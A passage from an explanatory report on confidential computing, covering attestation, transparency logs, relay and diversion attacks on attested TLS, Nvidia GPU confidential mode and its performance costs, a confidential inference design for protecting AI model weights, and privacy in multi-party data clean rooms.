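Intel handles the signing differently. The processor produces a report that only the same machine can verify. An SGX enclave from Intel then checks the report and signs it so that others can verify it, using a key that leads back to Intel's root certificate. The hospital's checks are much the same.

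Software makes these comparisons, and it can be flawed even when the chip works correctly, as two cases from August 2026 show. Cocos AI disclosed that its software for AMD machines could accept a report whose report data was empty or missing. Edgeless Systems, a German company, disclosed that the policies generated by its product Contrast failed to detect some substituted software images. Both flaws were rated critical.

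A valid report also does not rule out a compromise after startup. Measured boot records each component as it loads, so the registers stay the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in the running program. Requesting a new report every hour helps only if the guest also measures what it loads or changes after startup.

### Whether the software does what it promises

The hospital wants to know whether the chip is genuine, whether it is running the expected software, and whether that software keeps the X-rays private. It can check the first using the certificate chain and the second using the measurement, if it has the right value to compare it with. It cannot check the third through the hardware, because the chip will sign a valid report even for a program that leaks X-rays.

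Someone has to review the source code, but the chip measures the program compiled from it. A developer could publish harmless source and ship a program built from something else. Honest builds of the same source also often differ, because compilers and packaging tools insert timestamps and file paths or arrange files in varying order, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the developer used different source.

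A reproducible build removes these variations. Anyone who follows the published instructions gets an identical file and can calculate the measurement that the chip should report. A reviewer hired by the hospital can then check that the machine is running the code she read. Everything in the measurement has to be reproducible, which for a confidential virtual machine includes the kernel, the system libraries and the guest firmware. Reproducible builds would also let customers check that a TDX module signed by Intel matches the source that Intel publishes. They don't improve the review itself, so any leak the reviewer overlooks will still be in the build.

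Updates create another problem, since the developer may release a new version every week and the hospital cannot commission a review each time. With a transparency log, the developer has to enter the measurement of every release in a public, append-only record, and the hospital's software rejects any measurement that is not there. The log's entries are usually the leaves of a tree in which each higher node is the hash of the two below it, and the log's operator signs the top hash. To prove that a release is in the log, the operator supplies the neighboring hash at each level, about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries, and the hospital uses them to recompute the top. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Independent observers also have to compare the signed top hashes that different customers receive, because otherwise the operator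 could show one history to the hospital and another to everyone else.

The developer can still release a malicious version, but cannot send it to one hospital in secret, because its log entry stays visible for anyone to investigate later. This deters a developer with a reputation to protect. The log is much less useful if nobody watches it, or if the source is closed and the log contains only hashes that outsiders cannot connect to any code. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, has a working group on common formats for such logs.

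### Binding a report to a connection

The hospital in the example sends one key, but most services need a continuing encrypted connection. Nearly all of them use TLS, the protocol that also protects websites. In TLS 1.3, the client sends a value $g^x$ and the server replies with $g^y$. Both sides can then calculate the shared secret $g^{xy}$, but an eavesdropper cannot. The server sends a certificate containing its name and public key, then signs the conversation so far with the matching private key. After each side sends a final message, they encrypt application data with keys derived from the shared secret and a hash of the messages exchanged.

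A TLS certificate identifies the server but reveals nothing about its software. *Attested TLS* combines TLS with an attestation report, which describes the software but not the connection. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), Intel's paper on its RA-TLS protocol, warned that a compromised machine could present the properties of a different machine as its own. RA-TLS therefore includes the server's public key in the report and sends the report where the server's certificate would normally go.

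Two analyses published in 2026 found that this approach and its successors fail in different ways. Press coverage tended to merge them.

The first concerns diversion. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined Intel's RA-TLS and TLS-a, an IETF proposal that adds a nonce. Both replace the ordinary certificate with the report, so nothing identifies the server. A talk at FOSDEM (2026), a conference for open-source developers, added that the measurement also omits the server's hostname. An attacker on the network can therefore redirect the hospital to any TEE in the world that runs the same diagnostic program. The hospital then receives a genuine, fresh report that correctly describes the software but comes from a machine it did not intend to contact.

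The hospital may have chosen a cloud with guarded buildings to rule out physical attacks, but could still be connected to a machine that the attacker physically controls. Sardar and colleagues point out that an attacker could use a single compromised TEE anywhere against every attested connection of this kind.

One remedy is to keep the ordinary certificate and add attestation. *Separate but Together* (2025), which Sardar co-wrote, designs a protocol in which either the certificate or the attestation can fail without weakening the other. A draft submitted to the IETF attributes diversion to the lack of a unique hardware identifier in the report. Adding one would help only customers who know which identifiers to expect, and cloud providers don't normally tell customers which chips they will use. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organizations vouch for their own machines, so that a customer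 can require a server belonging to a particular company.

### The seven binding methods

The second analysis, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026), assumes that diversion has been fixed and examines relay attacks, in which the client's connection ends at the attacker's machine while the report comes from a genuine TEE elsewhere. It models attestation during the TLS handshake with ProVerif, a program that searches for logical flaws in a protocol. ProVerif assumes that the attacker controls the network but cannot break the encryption. The paper tests seven choices of what the server puts in the report data, and all seven allow relay attacks.

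| Value in the report data | Products and specifications that use it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce, part of every handshake | Meta's Private Processing, as first analyzed |
| Separate attestation nonce from the client | None named |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | None named |
| Server's public key | None named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None named |
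| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, the Confidential Computing Consortium's demonstration code, Meta's revised specification |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An early IETF draft |

The property they tested is simple to state. For every report $e$ and all secrets $x$ and $y$,

$$\text{Client}(e, x) \,\wedge\, \text{Server}(e, y) \;\Rightarrow\; x = y$$

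If a client accepts a report on a connection with secret $x$, and a server produced that report on a connection with secret $y$, the two connections must be the same. The secret can be the shared value $g^{xy}$ (level 1), the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message (level 2), or the key that encrypts the client's application data (level 3). Each level implies the ones below it. The hospital needs level 3 because the application data would include its X-rays.

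If the only safeguard is a nonce, an attacker can easily pass off a genuine TEE's report as its own. The attacker receives the hospital's nonce, sends it to a genuine TEE over a separate connection, and returns the resulting report to the hospital. The report doesn't identify the encryption keys used on the hospital's connection, so the hospital can't tell from it that those keys belong to the attacker.

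Adding the server's public key makes the attack much harder, because the attacker must also hold the matching private key to sign the handshake. Cocos AI generates a new key pair inside the TEE for each connection, so an attacker would have to extract the key during the handshake. Miladinovic and colleagues, who work on Cocos AI, acknowledged the attack but maintained that their protocol was secure as long as the private key never left the TEE.

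This is the main point of dispute about how serious the result is. Someone who can steal a key from a TEE can perhaps steal the X-rays too, in which case better binding would add little protection. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, reply that the TLS key is easier to compromise than the chip's signing key, because ordinary software in the guest generates it using the guest's source of random numbers. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that returned insufficiently random values while signaling success, although they do not show that it compromised any attested connection. A customer might reasonably buy attestation as a second line of defense for such cases, but the tested methods do not provide it.

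Attestation during the handshake may never reach level 3. TLS derives the application key partly from a hash of the handshake messages, one of which contains the report, so the report would have to include a value that depends on the report itself. Sardar and his coauthors propose a change to the server's signature message that would allow attestation during the handshake to reach level 2. The server can instead send the report after the handshake. Both sides can then derive a value unique to their connection, which the server can include in the report data. The client has to hold back its secrets until this second exchange is complete.

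### Disclosure, replies and the standards group

The researchers first informed a vendor on October 7, 2025. Cocos AI published an advisory on March 23, 2026, and the public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, followed three days later. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register, mentions the CVE alongside Meta and Contrast. However, the US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, covers only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. The severity score is 7.5 out of 10, based on local access and high attack complexity according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), which is consistent with the need to steal a private key.

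The security firm Trail of Bits had already audited Meta's WhatsApp service and found other attestation flaws, but it missed the relay attack. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to an IETF mailing list, Sardar (2026) reports that the auditors had not used formal methods.

Most of the affected projects changed their approach within a year. The Confidential Computing Consortium's group archived its demonstration code in July 2026, and a day later the authors withdrew the IETF draft that the code implemented. Edgeless Systems published an advisory on relay attacks the same month. In September, Privasys, a smaller vendor, switched to attestation after the handshake. Cocos AI replaced its design in version 0.9.0, which achieves level 2 according to Oina and Miladinovic's *Beyond the Identity Crisis*. *Early Attestation Considered Very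 Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, draft dated November 26, 2026) states that Contrast and Meta's system remain vulnerable.

The same draft counts 20 published CVEs and 39 security advisories. It acknowledges that these totals include mistakes in parsing, key storage and authorization, so they are a poor measure of the binding flaw. The September version also compared severity scores and concluded that attested TLS was among the weakest links in confidential computing. That comparison is unconvincing because it gives no score to TEE.fail, a physical attack that exposed protected data. The attack was left out because it never received a CVE, and chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

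Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, replied that the hardware was sound and that only one way of using it had failed. It is right about the hardware, which the analysis assumed to be sound. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends attesting each TEE first, giving it a shared secret if it passes, and building the encrypted connection from that secret. This method does not by itself prevent diversion, although Van Lare claims that it does because an impostor could not pass attestation. In a diversion attack, the other machine is a genuine TEE running the right software, so it would pass and receive the secret unless the customer also checked whose machine it was. Delivering the secret safely also requires some way of binding the report to the recipient's key.

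At the IETF, the Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group handles this matter. Sardar (2026) describes it as the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer et al., 2026) proposes keeping attestation inside the handshake, so that each side can assess the other before any application data flows. A rival draft, which Sardar coauthored, sends the report after the handshake. Sardar and his coauthors object to the handshake approach because long connections need fresh reports, so a system would have to support the later exchange anyway. Sardar has a stake in the outcome, but he and his colleagues have published their ProVerif models, so others can check them. In September 2026, the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* listed only a document on use cases as adopted by the group. Both protocol proposals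 were still individual drafts.

Some developers are building tools without waiting for a standard. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changing the application, its certificates or its TLS library. The evaluation used a server with a chip from the Chinese company Hygon.

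### The chip maker as root of trust

Even a perfectly bound report depends on the chip maker's root key. Whoever controls AMD's root key could generate a key pair on a laptop, certify it as the key of a genuine chip, and sign a report with any measurement, firmware version and nonce. The report would pass all four of the hospital's checks, and nothing in it would reveal the forgery. A thief, a dishonest employee or a government able to compel the company could do this. AMD also signs the chip's firmware, so it could instead release a version that reports false measurements.

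If someone steals a single chip's key, AMD can revoke that key's certificate once it learns of the theft. Until then, the thief can forge reports that appear to come from that chip, and these will deceive any customer who accepts every genuine AMD processor. Researchers have forged reports in this way. A stolen root key would be far worse, because revoking it would also invalidate the certificates of honest customers' machines.

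Buying from Intel or Hygon instead only moves this trust to another company, and perhaps another country. In principle, a customer could run the same work on chips from two makers and compare the results. That would make it harder to falsify the output undetected, but it would put the X-rays on two machines, either of which could leak them.

Few customers check the report themselves, so the IETF's general model of attestation separates the verifier, which evaluates the report, from the relying party, which decides whether to send its data. The draft standard for reference values, in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to evaluate complex evidence. The hospital can forward the report to a verification service and wait for the result, or the server can get a signed result in advance and show it to the hospital like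 a passport.

A good attestation service keeps up with revoked certificates, firmware updates and the formats of several chip makers. If the cloud provider runs the service, the provider is approving its own machines. Customers must then either trust the provider, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary, or repeat the checks themselves.

The service has to rely on the same maker's signature as the hospital would, and the hospital now has to trust the service as well. It can also be hard to find out what a verdict means. At an IETF meeting on machines that need several verifiers, such as those combining a processor with a graphics chip, a speaker said that vendors regard their rules for judging reports as intellectual property and do not want to release them. Verifiers have bugs too. The November draft by Sardar and colleagues lists several advisories, at least one of them critical,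 against Veraison, an open-source verification project. *TrustMee* (2026) tries to simplify the verifier by having the TEE supply the code that checks its own report, but the verifier then needs another reason to trust that code. Using two independent services could expose a mistake by one of them, but both would accept a report signed under a stolen root key.

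## Extending protection to graphics processors and AI models

So far, the hospital's diagnostic program has run on the server's main processor. Large AI models run mainly on accelerators, separate chips specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks. The most widely used are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). A confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects only the main processor's memory. To run a model on a GPU, the CVM must send the GPU the user's prompt and the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) points out that an untrusted hypervisor could observe these transfers if the GPU is an ordinary one. The host's administrators could also read such a GPU's memory directly.

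Suppose a doctor at the hospital sends a patient's history to a language model and asks for a summary. An AI company owns the model, and a cloud provider operates the server. The hospital wants to hide the history from both companies, and the AI company wants to hide its weights from the cloud provider.

### From the virtual machine to the GPU

Nvidia introduced confidential mode with its H100 chip. On that chip and its successor, Blackwell, the mode requires a host processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, preferably SEV-SNP. When the CVM starts, Nvidia's driver inside it and the firmware inside the GPU agree on a shared secret, much as the two ends of a TLS connection do. From that secret they derive separate keys for each direction and type of traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), an independent analysis from IBM and Ohio State University, lists 44 such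 keys for one H100.

The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so the doctor's prompt takes an indirect route:

1. The CVM encrypts the prompt and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read.
2. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices.
3. An engine on the GPU checks that nobody has altered the message, decrypts it and writes the plaintext into a protected region of the GPU's own memory.
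4. The GPU runs the model and returns the summary through another bounce buffer, under a different key.

The link uses AES-GCM, a form of encryption that also produces an authentication tag:

$$(C_i, T_i) = \mathrm{AES\text{-}GCM}_K(n_i, P_i), \qquad n_{i+1} = n_i + 1$$

Here $P_i$ is the message, $C_i$ the ciphertext, $T_i$ the tag and $n_i$ a counter. Identical prompts produce different ciphertexts because the counter has changed. The receiver keeps its own count, so if the operator resends an old message, the tag does not match and decryption fails. The link therefore has the replay protection that server memory lacks.

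Inside the GPU, a firewall stops the host from reading the protected region. Once a computing unit has used protected memory, the hardware prevents it from accessing any other memory, so a program cannot write the patient's history to memory the host can read. The GPU also disables its debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Before another customer can use the chip, the firmware deletes the keys and wipes the memory.

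### Attesting two chips

The GPU signs its own attestation report because the CVM's report does not prove that the device on the other end of the link is a genuine GPU in confidential mode. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacturing. At startup, the GPU combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key for signing the report. A chain of five certificates connects that key to Nvidia's root.

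A verification program in the CVM checks the certificate chain against its own copy of the root certificate and queries Nvidia for any revocations. It then compares the measurements in the report, of which there can be up to 64, with the values Nvidia publishes for that firmware and driver. If they match, the CVM can let the GPU accept work.

The hospital is outside the CVM, so it needs evidence about both chips. Nvidia's attestation service accepts reports from the GPU and the main processor as a bundle, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. No one should send the CVM a decryption key until both reports pass.

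The main processor's attestation report matters more than the GPU's because it covers the driver that negotiates with the GPU and the program that checks it. If that software is sound, it will reject a fake GPU. But the signatures on the two reports do not by themselves prove that the chips are in the same machine. Researchers who compromised a host processor through physical access exploited this by using an attestation from an Nvidia chip elsewhere.

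### Plaintext inside the package

The GPU's computing units need plaintext, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 also leaves data unencrypted in the GPU's main memory. The firewall keeps software out of this memory, while protection against physical attack relies on the chip's packaging. Unlike a server's removable memory modules, a GPU's high-bandwidth memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor, with dense wiring under protective layers. Gu and colleagues judge that opening the package to probe those wires would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks.

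It is unclear whether Blackwell encrypts this memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that it does, but Nvidia's own white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes new encryption only on the links between Blackwell chips and does not mention memory encryption. Until Nvidia documents memory encryption, a cautious customer should assume that the package is the only physical barrier.

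The GPU's sealed package does not protect the host. The white paper, from August 2025, lists as a goal that circuit boards on the PCIe link or the server's memory bus "cannot leak data or code". Nvidia depends on Intel and AMD to protect the memory bus, and two months later researchers read protected data from it. The prompt passes through the CVM in plaintext before reaching the GPU, so an attacker can target the server's memory modules instead of the sealed package.

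### Independent security analysis

Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of Nvidia's system from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages, because the company publishes only high-level descriptions and much of the software is closed-source. They tested one H100 with an AMD host and reported their findings to Nvidia.

Researchers first scanned the GPU's control registers from the host, as a malicious administrator might. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the locations returned zero. Another 1,042 returned nonzero values, and Nvidia has not publicly explained what most of these locations contain.

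They then traced the messages between the CVM and the GPU and found that Nvidia had encrypted the contents of commands but left much of the surrounding information exposed. The host can see when the driver issues a command, and it can alter the pointers that mark the next command in the queue, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The duration of large transfers reveals something about their size. The host could also tamper with the signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory, because that signal is unprotected.

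None of these leaks exposed a prompt or a model's weights, and the paper does not demonstrate a complete attack. However, the authors could not fully examine CUDA, the Nvidia software that programs use to run work on the GPU, because its main components are closed-source. Those components transfer prompts and weights, so the analysis is least informative about the data customers most want to protect.

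### From one chip to a rack

At first, confidential mode assigned a single GPU to each CVM. Many models are too large for one GPU and need several, which exchange intermediate results over Nvidia's fast NVLink connections. For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, Nvidia added a mode called Protected PCIe that gives one CVM all eight GPUs in a server. It encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted to keep it fast. Someone who could tap the NVLink connections could read data derived from the doctor's prompt.

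Blackwell encrypts NVLink too, for up to eight GPUs. Nvidia also sold Blackwell chips in racks of 72, but their confidential mode did not cover a whole rack. In January, Nvidia (2026) presented the successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it says protects 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and the connections among them as a single unit. Nvidia makes both kinds of processor, so the customer no longer has to trust Intel or AMD as well. However, a mistake by Nvidia or a key stolen from it could now undermine the protection of the whole rack.

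The rack is now a product rather than a plan. Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported in June that it was entering volume production, and the cloud company CoreWeave began offering it in October, according to Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*. Nvidia lists Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing. Renting a rack and renting it in confidential mode are different things, though, because the cloud company also has to install and sell the supported configuration. In cloud services, the protection can lag well behind the chips:

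| Technology | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One Hopper GPU in a CVM | Shipping; Google made Hopper GPUs generally available in its shared-data service in June |
| Eight Hopper GPUs, NVLink unencrypted | Shipping |
| Up to eight Blackwell GPUs, NVLink encrypted | Shipping |
| Google's virtual machines with smaller Blackwell GPUs | Preview since June |
| Vera Rubin rack of 72 GPUs | Hardware shipping; Nvidia lists confidential computing as supported |
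| Direct GPU access to a CVM's private memory | Specified, with software support incomplete |

*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes the Google offerings. It lists AMD's SEV, not the newer SEV-SNP, as the protection for the preview machines. If this does mean the older version, a hostile hypervisor could still corrupt or replay the host's memory, so a customer would need to check which version the machines use. The post also mentions that Apple runs part of its private AI service on Blackwell chips in Google's cloud.

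Direct access would remove the need for bounce buffers. Under the TDISP standard, a CVM could verify a device and then let it read private memory over a hardware-encrypted link. Nvidia's white paper presents this as an option for Blackwell with suitable processors, firmware and drivers. But Gu and colleagues report that, according to its release notes, a later Nvidia driver still supported only bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for the encrypted link in February 2026.

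In October 2026 Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, which Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) describes as a way for leading AI developers to run models on dedicated servers owned by other companies. The developer operates and verifies the whole machine, and its owner stays outside the trusted boundary.

Nvidia's was the first commercial confidential computing design for GPUs, according to Gu and colleagues. Researchers have also designed protection for other types of accelerator, including Graphcore's IPU. A cloud provider can instead attach an ordinary accelerator to a protected environment on the main processor and use hardware controls to block all other access. This does not encrypt data on the link between the two, so someone who taps the wires can read it.

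### Why moving data costs more than computing

Published slowdowns range from under 1% to more than 60%. The delays arise when the main processor and the GPU exchange data or instructions, and when GPUs communicate with each other. Arithmetic adds almost no delay because the GPU computes on plaintext at its normal speed.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on the same server with confidential mode on and off. The server had an Intel processor with TDX and eight B200s, a Blackwell model. A language model generates one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and the main processor usually sends the GPU many small jobs for each token. Submitting a job took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. With the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, a common serving program submitted about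 185 jobs per step, which adds

$$185 \times 12.25\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.27\ \text{ms}$$

For a batch of eight requests, each step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode, close to the prediction, and throughput fell by a third. Encryption itself used only 0.5% of the main processor's time. A larger batch reduces the loss by spreading the same delay over more tokens. Software can also record the whole sequence of jobs and submit it at once, which in an artificial test cut the added time per step from 141% to 4%. The delay per job can vary on the same hardware, and rose to about 31 microseconds when the CVM had all eight GPUs.

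Waiting for data to leave the GPU causes a separate loss. Serving software normally starts the next step while it copies the last token back from the GPU. In confidential mode, the copy goes through a bounce buffer and the software has to wait for it, leaving the GPU idle. This reduced the throughput of another small model, Qwen3-8B, by 34% to 39%. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread and made other changes, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% in their main test. Most of the penalty on a single chip therefore comes from software that developers have not yet adapted.

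Bulk transfers are also much slower. In one test, data moved to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. This slows model loading but hardly matters afterward if the weights stay on the GPU.

Encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18% and roughly quadrupled the delay for small messages. Software cannot remove this overhead, but it can reduce the traffic. GPUs exchange the most data while processing a prompt, so requests with short answers slow down the most. MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, lost 14.4% of its throughput on eight GPUs when it generated 256 tokens per request, but only about 3% when it generated 2,048. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the latter loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the speed.

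Nvidia's own tests used the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on B300 chips, a later Blackwell version. The company advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its detailed results range from 92.5% to 99%, and the lowest was for 128 simultaneous requests with short prompts.

Results for older chips are less consistent. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports a loss of 4% to 8% on an H100, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 11.5% to 20.2% under load, and the larger of its two models reached its limit earlier. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured overhead on an H200 that fell from 62.8% to 35.0% as the batch grew. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that differences in software and batch size could explain much of the disagreement.

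| Source | Hardware | Model | Load | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Increasing simultaneous requests | 11.5–20.2% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3.5-9B | Batch of 8 | 33% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 requests | 34–39% less throughput |
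| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 requests | Under 1% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, 2,048 tokens out | About 3% less throughput |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 requests | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, training | 16-bit numbers | 13% more time |
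| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Same model, training | 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

Asad and Grunseid put the overhead for training at 10% to 13%, but this range leaves out their own 8-bit result. They also did not measure work spread across several servers. The overhead there is probably higher, because confidential mode blocks the direct path that GPUs in different servers normally use to exchange data.

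### The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design

A service that can keep secrets from all the companies involved needs more than a protected GPU. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Claude's developer, Anthropic, sets out a design for the other parts. The design can protect the user's data, the model's weights or both, and protecting each one requires its own arrangements.

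The AI company encrypts its weights before uploading them to the cloud. The program that will run the model contains no secrets, so every party can inspect its code. The cloud provider starts the program in a trusted execution environment and passes it the encrypted weights. As with the hospital's X-rays, the program receives the decryption key after attestation, but here a key management system checks the attestation report and releases the key.

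The doctor's software checks a report from the same environment, then encrypts the patient's history so that only the program can decrypt it. Many services instead decrypt prompts when they enter the cloud provider's systems and then forward them to the protected program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this protects the model's weights but not the user's data, because the provider has already seen the prompt.

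With current Nvidia chips, the weights pass through two protected environments, because the program on the main processor decrypts them and re-encrypts them for the GPU. The paper also describes an accelerator that obtains the key itself, so the main processor only passes along ciphertext. That would keep the decrypted weights out of the server's vulnerable memory.

Whoever controls the key management system can bypass these protections. The cloud provider's system is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over the AI company's cloud account could edit one access rule and decrypt the weights outside any protected environment. The AI company could instead run the system on its own hardware, but it would then be responsible for checking attestation reports correctly. The system could also run inside a trusted execution environment so that the key never leaves it, but many of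 these environments lack the permanent storage this requires. Wherever the system runs, it must reject old versions of the program, or an attacker could start one with a known flaw, let it receive the key and then exploit the flaw.

The choice matters most for models whose theft would be dangerous. RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, and the top two are meant to withstand leading cyber institutions and the most capable states. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, these two levels require the key to be created and stored inside the protected environment, and the environment to resist physical attack. Intel and AMD exclude attacks on the memory bus from their threat models, so a system that decrypts weights on their processors needs guards and other physical security to meet the second requirement.

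The design protects a model only while it is answering requests. It does not cover training or fine-tuning, and an unencrypted backup from either would give a thief the weights without any attack on the chip. It also treats the accelerator as a single device and does not cover the links between accelerators, which the largest models depend on. For the most dangerous models, the paper suggests hiding the weights even from the company that trained them, which would mean training inside a protected environment or destroying every unencrypted copy afterward.

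Experts regard this work as important but incomplete. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked possible security projects. Confidential computing for weights, code and data came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Several authors work for Irregular, which could benefit from more spending on AI security.

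AI companies are using confidential computing to put models on machines that their customers own. IT-Online reports that Google offers its Gemini models this way on Blackwell hardware, protecting both the customer's prompts and the model. Nvidia lists a similar arrangement between Dell and SpaceXAI. In these arrangements, the AI company needs protection from the customer, who can keep the server for years and open it in private.

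## Joint analysis of data that no party may see

A TEE can take secrets from several parties who do not trust each other and return only a result that they have all agreed to. Companies sell this as a data clean room, a shared environment for analyzing several parties' data. In an ordinary clean room, access controls keep participants from seeing each other's data, but everyone has to trust the company that runs it. In a confidential clean room, each participant can check the program through attestation, and the TEE keeps that company from reading the data.

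Suppose hospital A prescribed a new blood thinner to 1,200 patients and wants to know how many of them later had serious bleeding. Most would have gone to the emergency department of hospital B. Neither hospital may show the other its patient list, so they proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a short program that matches the two lists by patient number, counts the matches and outputs the count. Each hospital reads the source code, builds it and calculates the measurement to expect.
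2. A cloud provider starts the program in a TEE. Each hospital sends its own nonce and checks the attestation report itself.
3. Each hospital uploads its list in encrypted form and releases the key to the TEE once the report has passed. The program needs both keys, so either hospital can stop the analysis by withholding its own.
4. The program decrypts the lists, finds 48 patients on both and sends that number to the hospitals.
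5. It erases the lists and the keys and shuts down.

Hospital A learns that 4% of its patients bled, but not which ones. Hospital B doesn't learn who takes the drug.

The program is in effect the contract between the hospitals, because the TEE releases whatever the program outputs. Participants therefore need staff who can audit and compile the software, or a contractor they trust to do it, according to *JOCONDE D2.1 Technology Survey and Analysis* (Pullonen-Raudvere, Kisand and colleagues, 2024), a report for Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The report also warns that data may survive deletion, because if the program stores encrypted data on disk, somebody could copy it and wait for a flaw that breaks the encryption.

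A TEE also does not check whether the lists are true. Allen and colleagues make the general point that trusted hardware can confirm where a program's data came from, but not that the source is right. Hospital B could submit one real patient number and 5,000 invented ones. The count would then be 1 if that patient takes the blood thinner and 0 if not, and every attestation check would still succeed.

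### What the result gives away

Ricciato (2023), who works on statistical methods at Eurostat, distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. TEEs provide input privacy, meaning that nobody learns more about the data than the result reveals. Output privacy, which limits what the result reveals, requires other methods.

Suppose the hospitals' program also lets them choose subgroups. A query about women over 90 from a certain village might cover a single patient, and an answer of 1 would reveal that she bled. The usual defense is to have the program refuse to report on groups of fewer than, say, ten people. But hospital A can get around this with two broad questions. The count for all patients is 48, and the count for everyone except women over 90 from that village is 47. Both groups are large enough to pass, and subtracting one answer from the other reveals that she bled. Even a fixed question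 can leak information if the hospitals repeat it on updated lists. If the count rises from 48 to 49 in a week when only one patient joined the list, the new patient bled.

Fixing the permitted queries in the approved code prevents hospital A from inventing the second question. If analysts need more freedom, the program can limit the number of queries or reject any that nearly duplicate an earlier one. It must then keep a reliable record of past queries that survives restarts. An operator could reset the count by restoring an old copy of the program's saved state, so the record needs protection against rollback as well as encryption.

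Differential privacy adds random noise to the answers and puts a number on the remaining risk. A randomized program $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set of outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

In other words, changing one patient's record can make any output at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely. One patient changes a count by at most 1, so the program can meet this condition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$ to each count. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The true answers of 48 and 47 might come out as 46 and 51, and the difference between these noisy answers would reveal little about the woman from the village.

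The definition also limits what an attacker can infer with outside knowledge. An attacker who knows every other record and puts the chance that she bled at 50% can raise that estimate to at most 62% after one answer. But the values of $\varepsilon$ add up over repeated queries. After ten such answers, the total is 5 and the limit rises to 99%. The program therefore has to keep a privacy budget and stop answering when the hospitals have used it up.

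Noise of this size barely affects a finding of 48 cases in 1,200, but it would hide a side effect that occurred in two people. The hospitals must balance precision against privacy when they write the program, and attestation then lets each of them confirm that the code adds the agreed amount of noise.

### Deployments in four sectors

Most published deployments are trials, and the companies that supplied the technology wrote most of the accounts.

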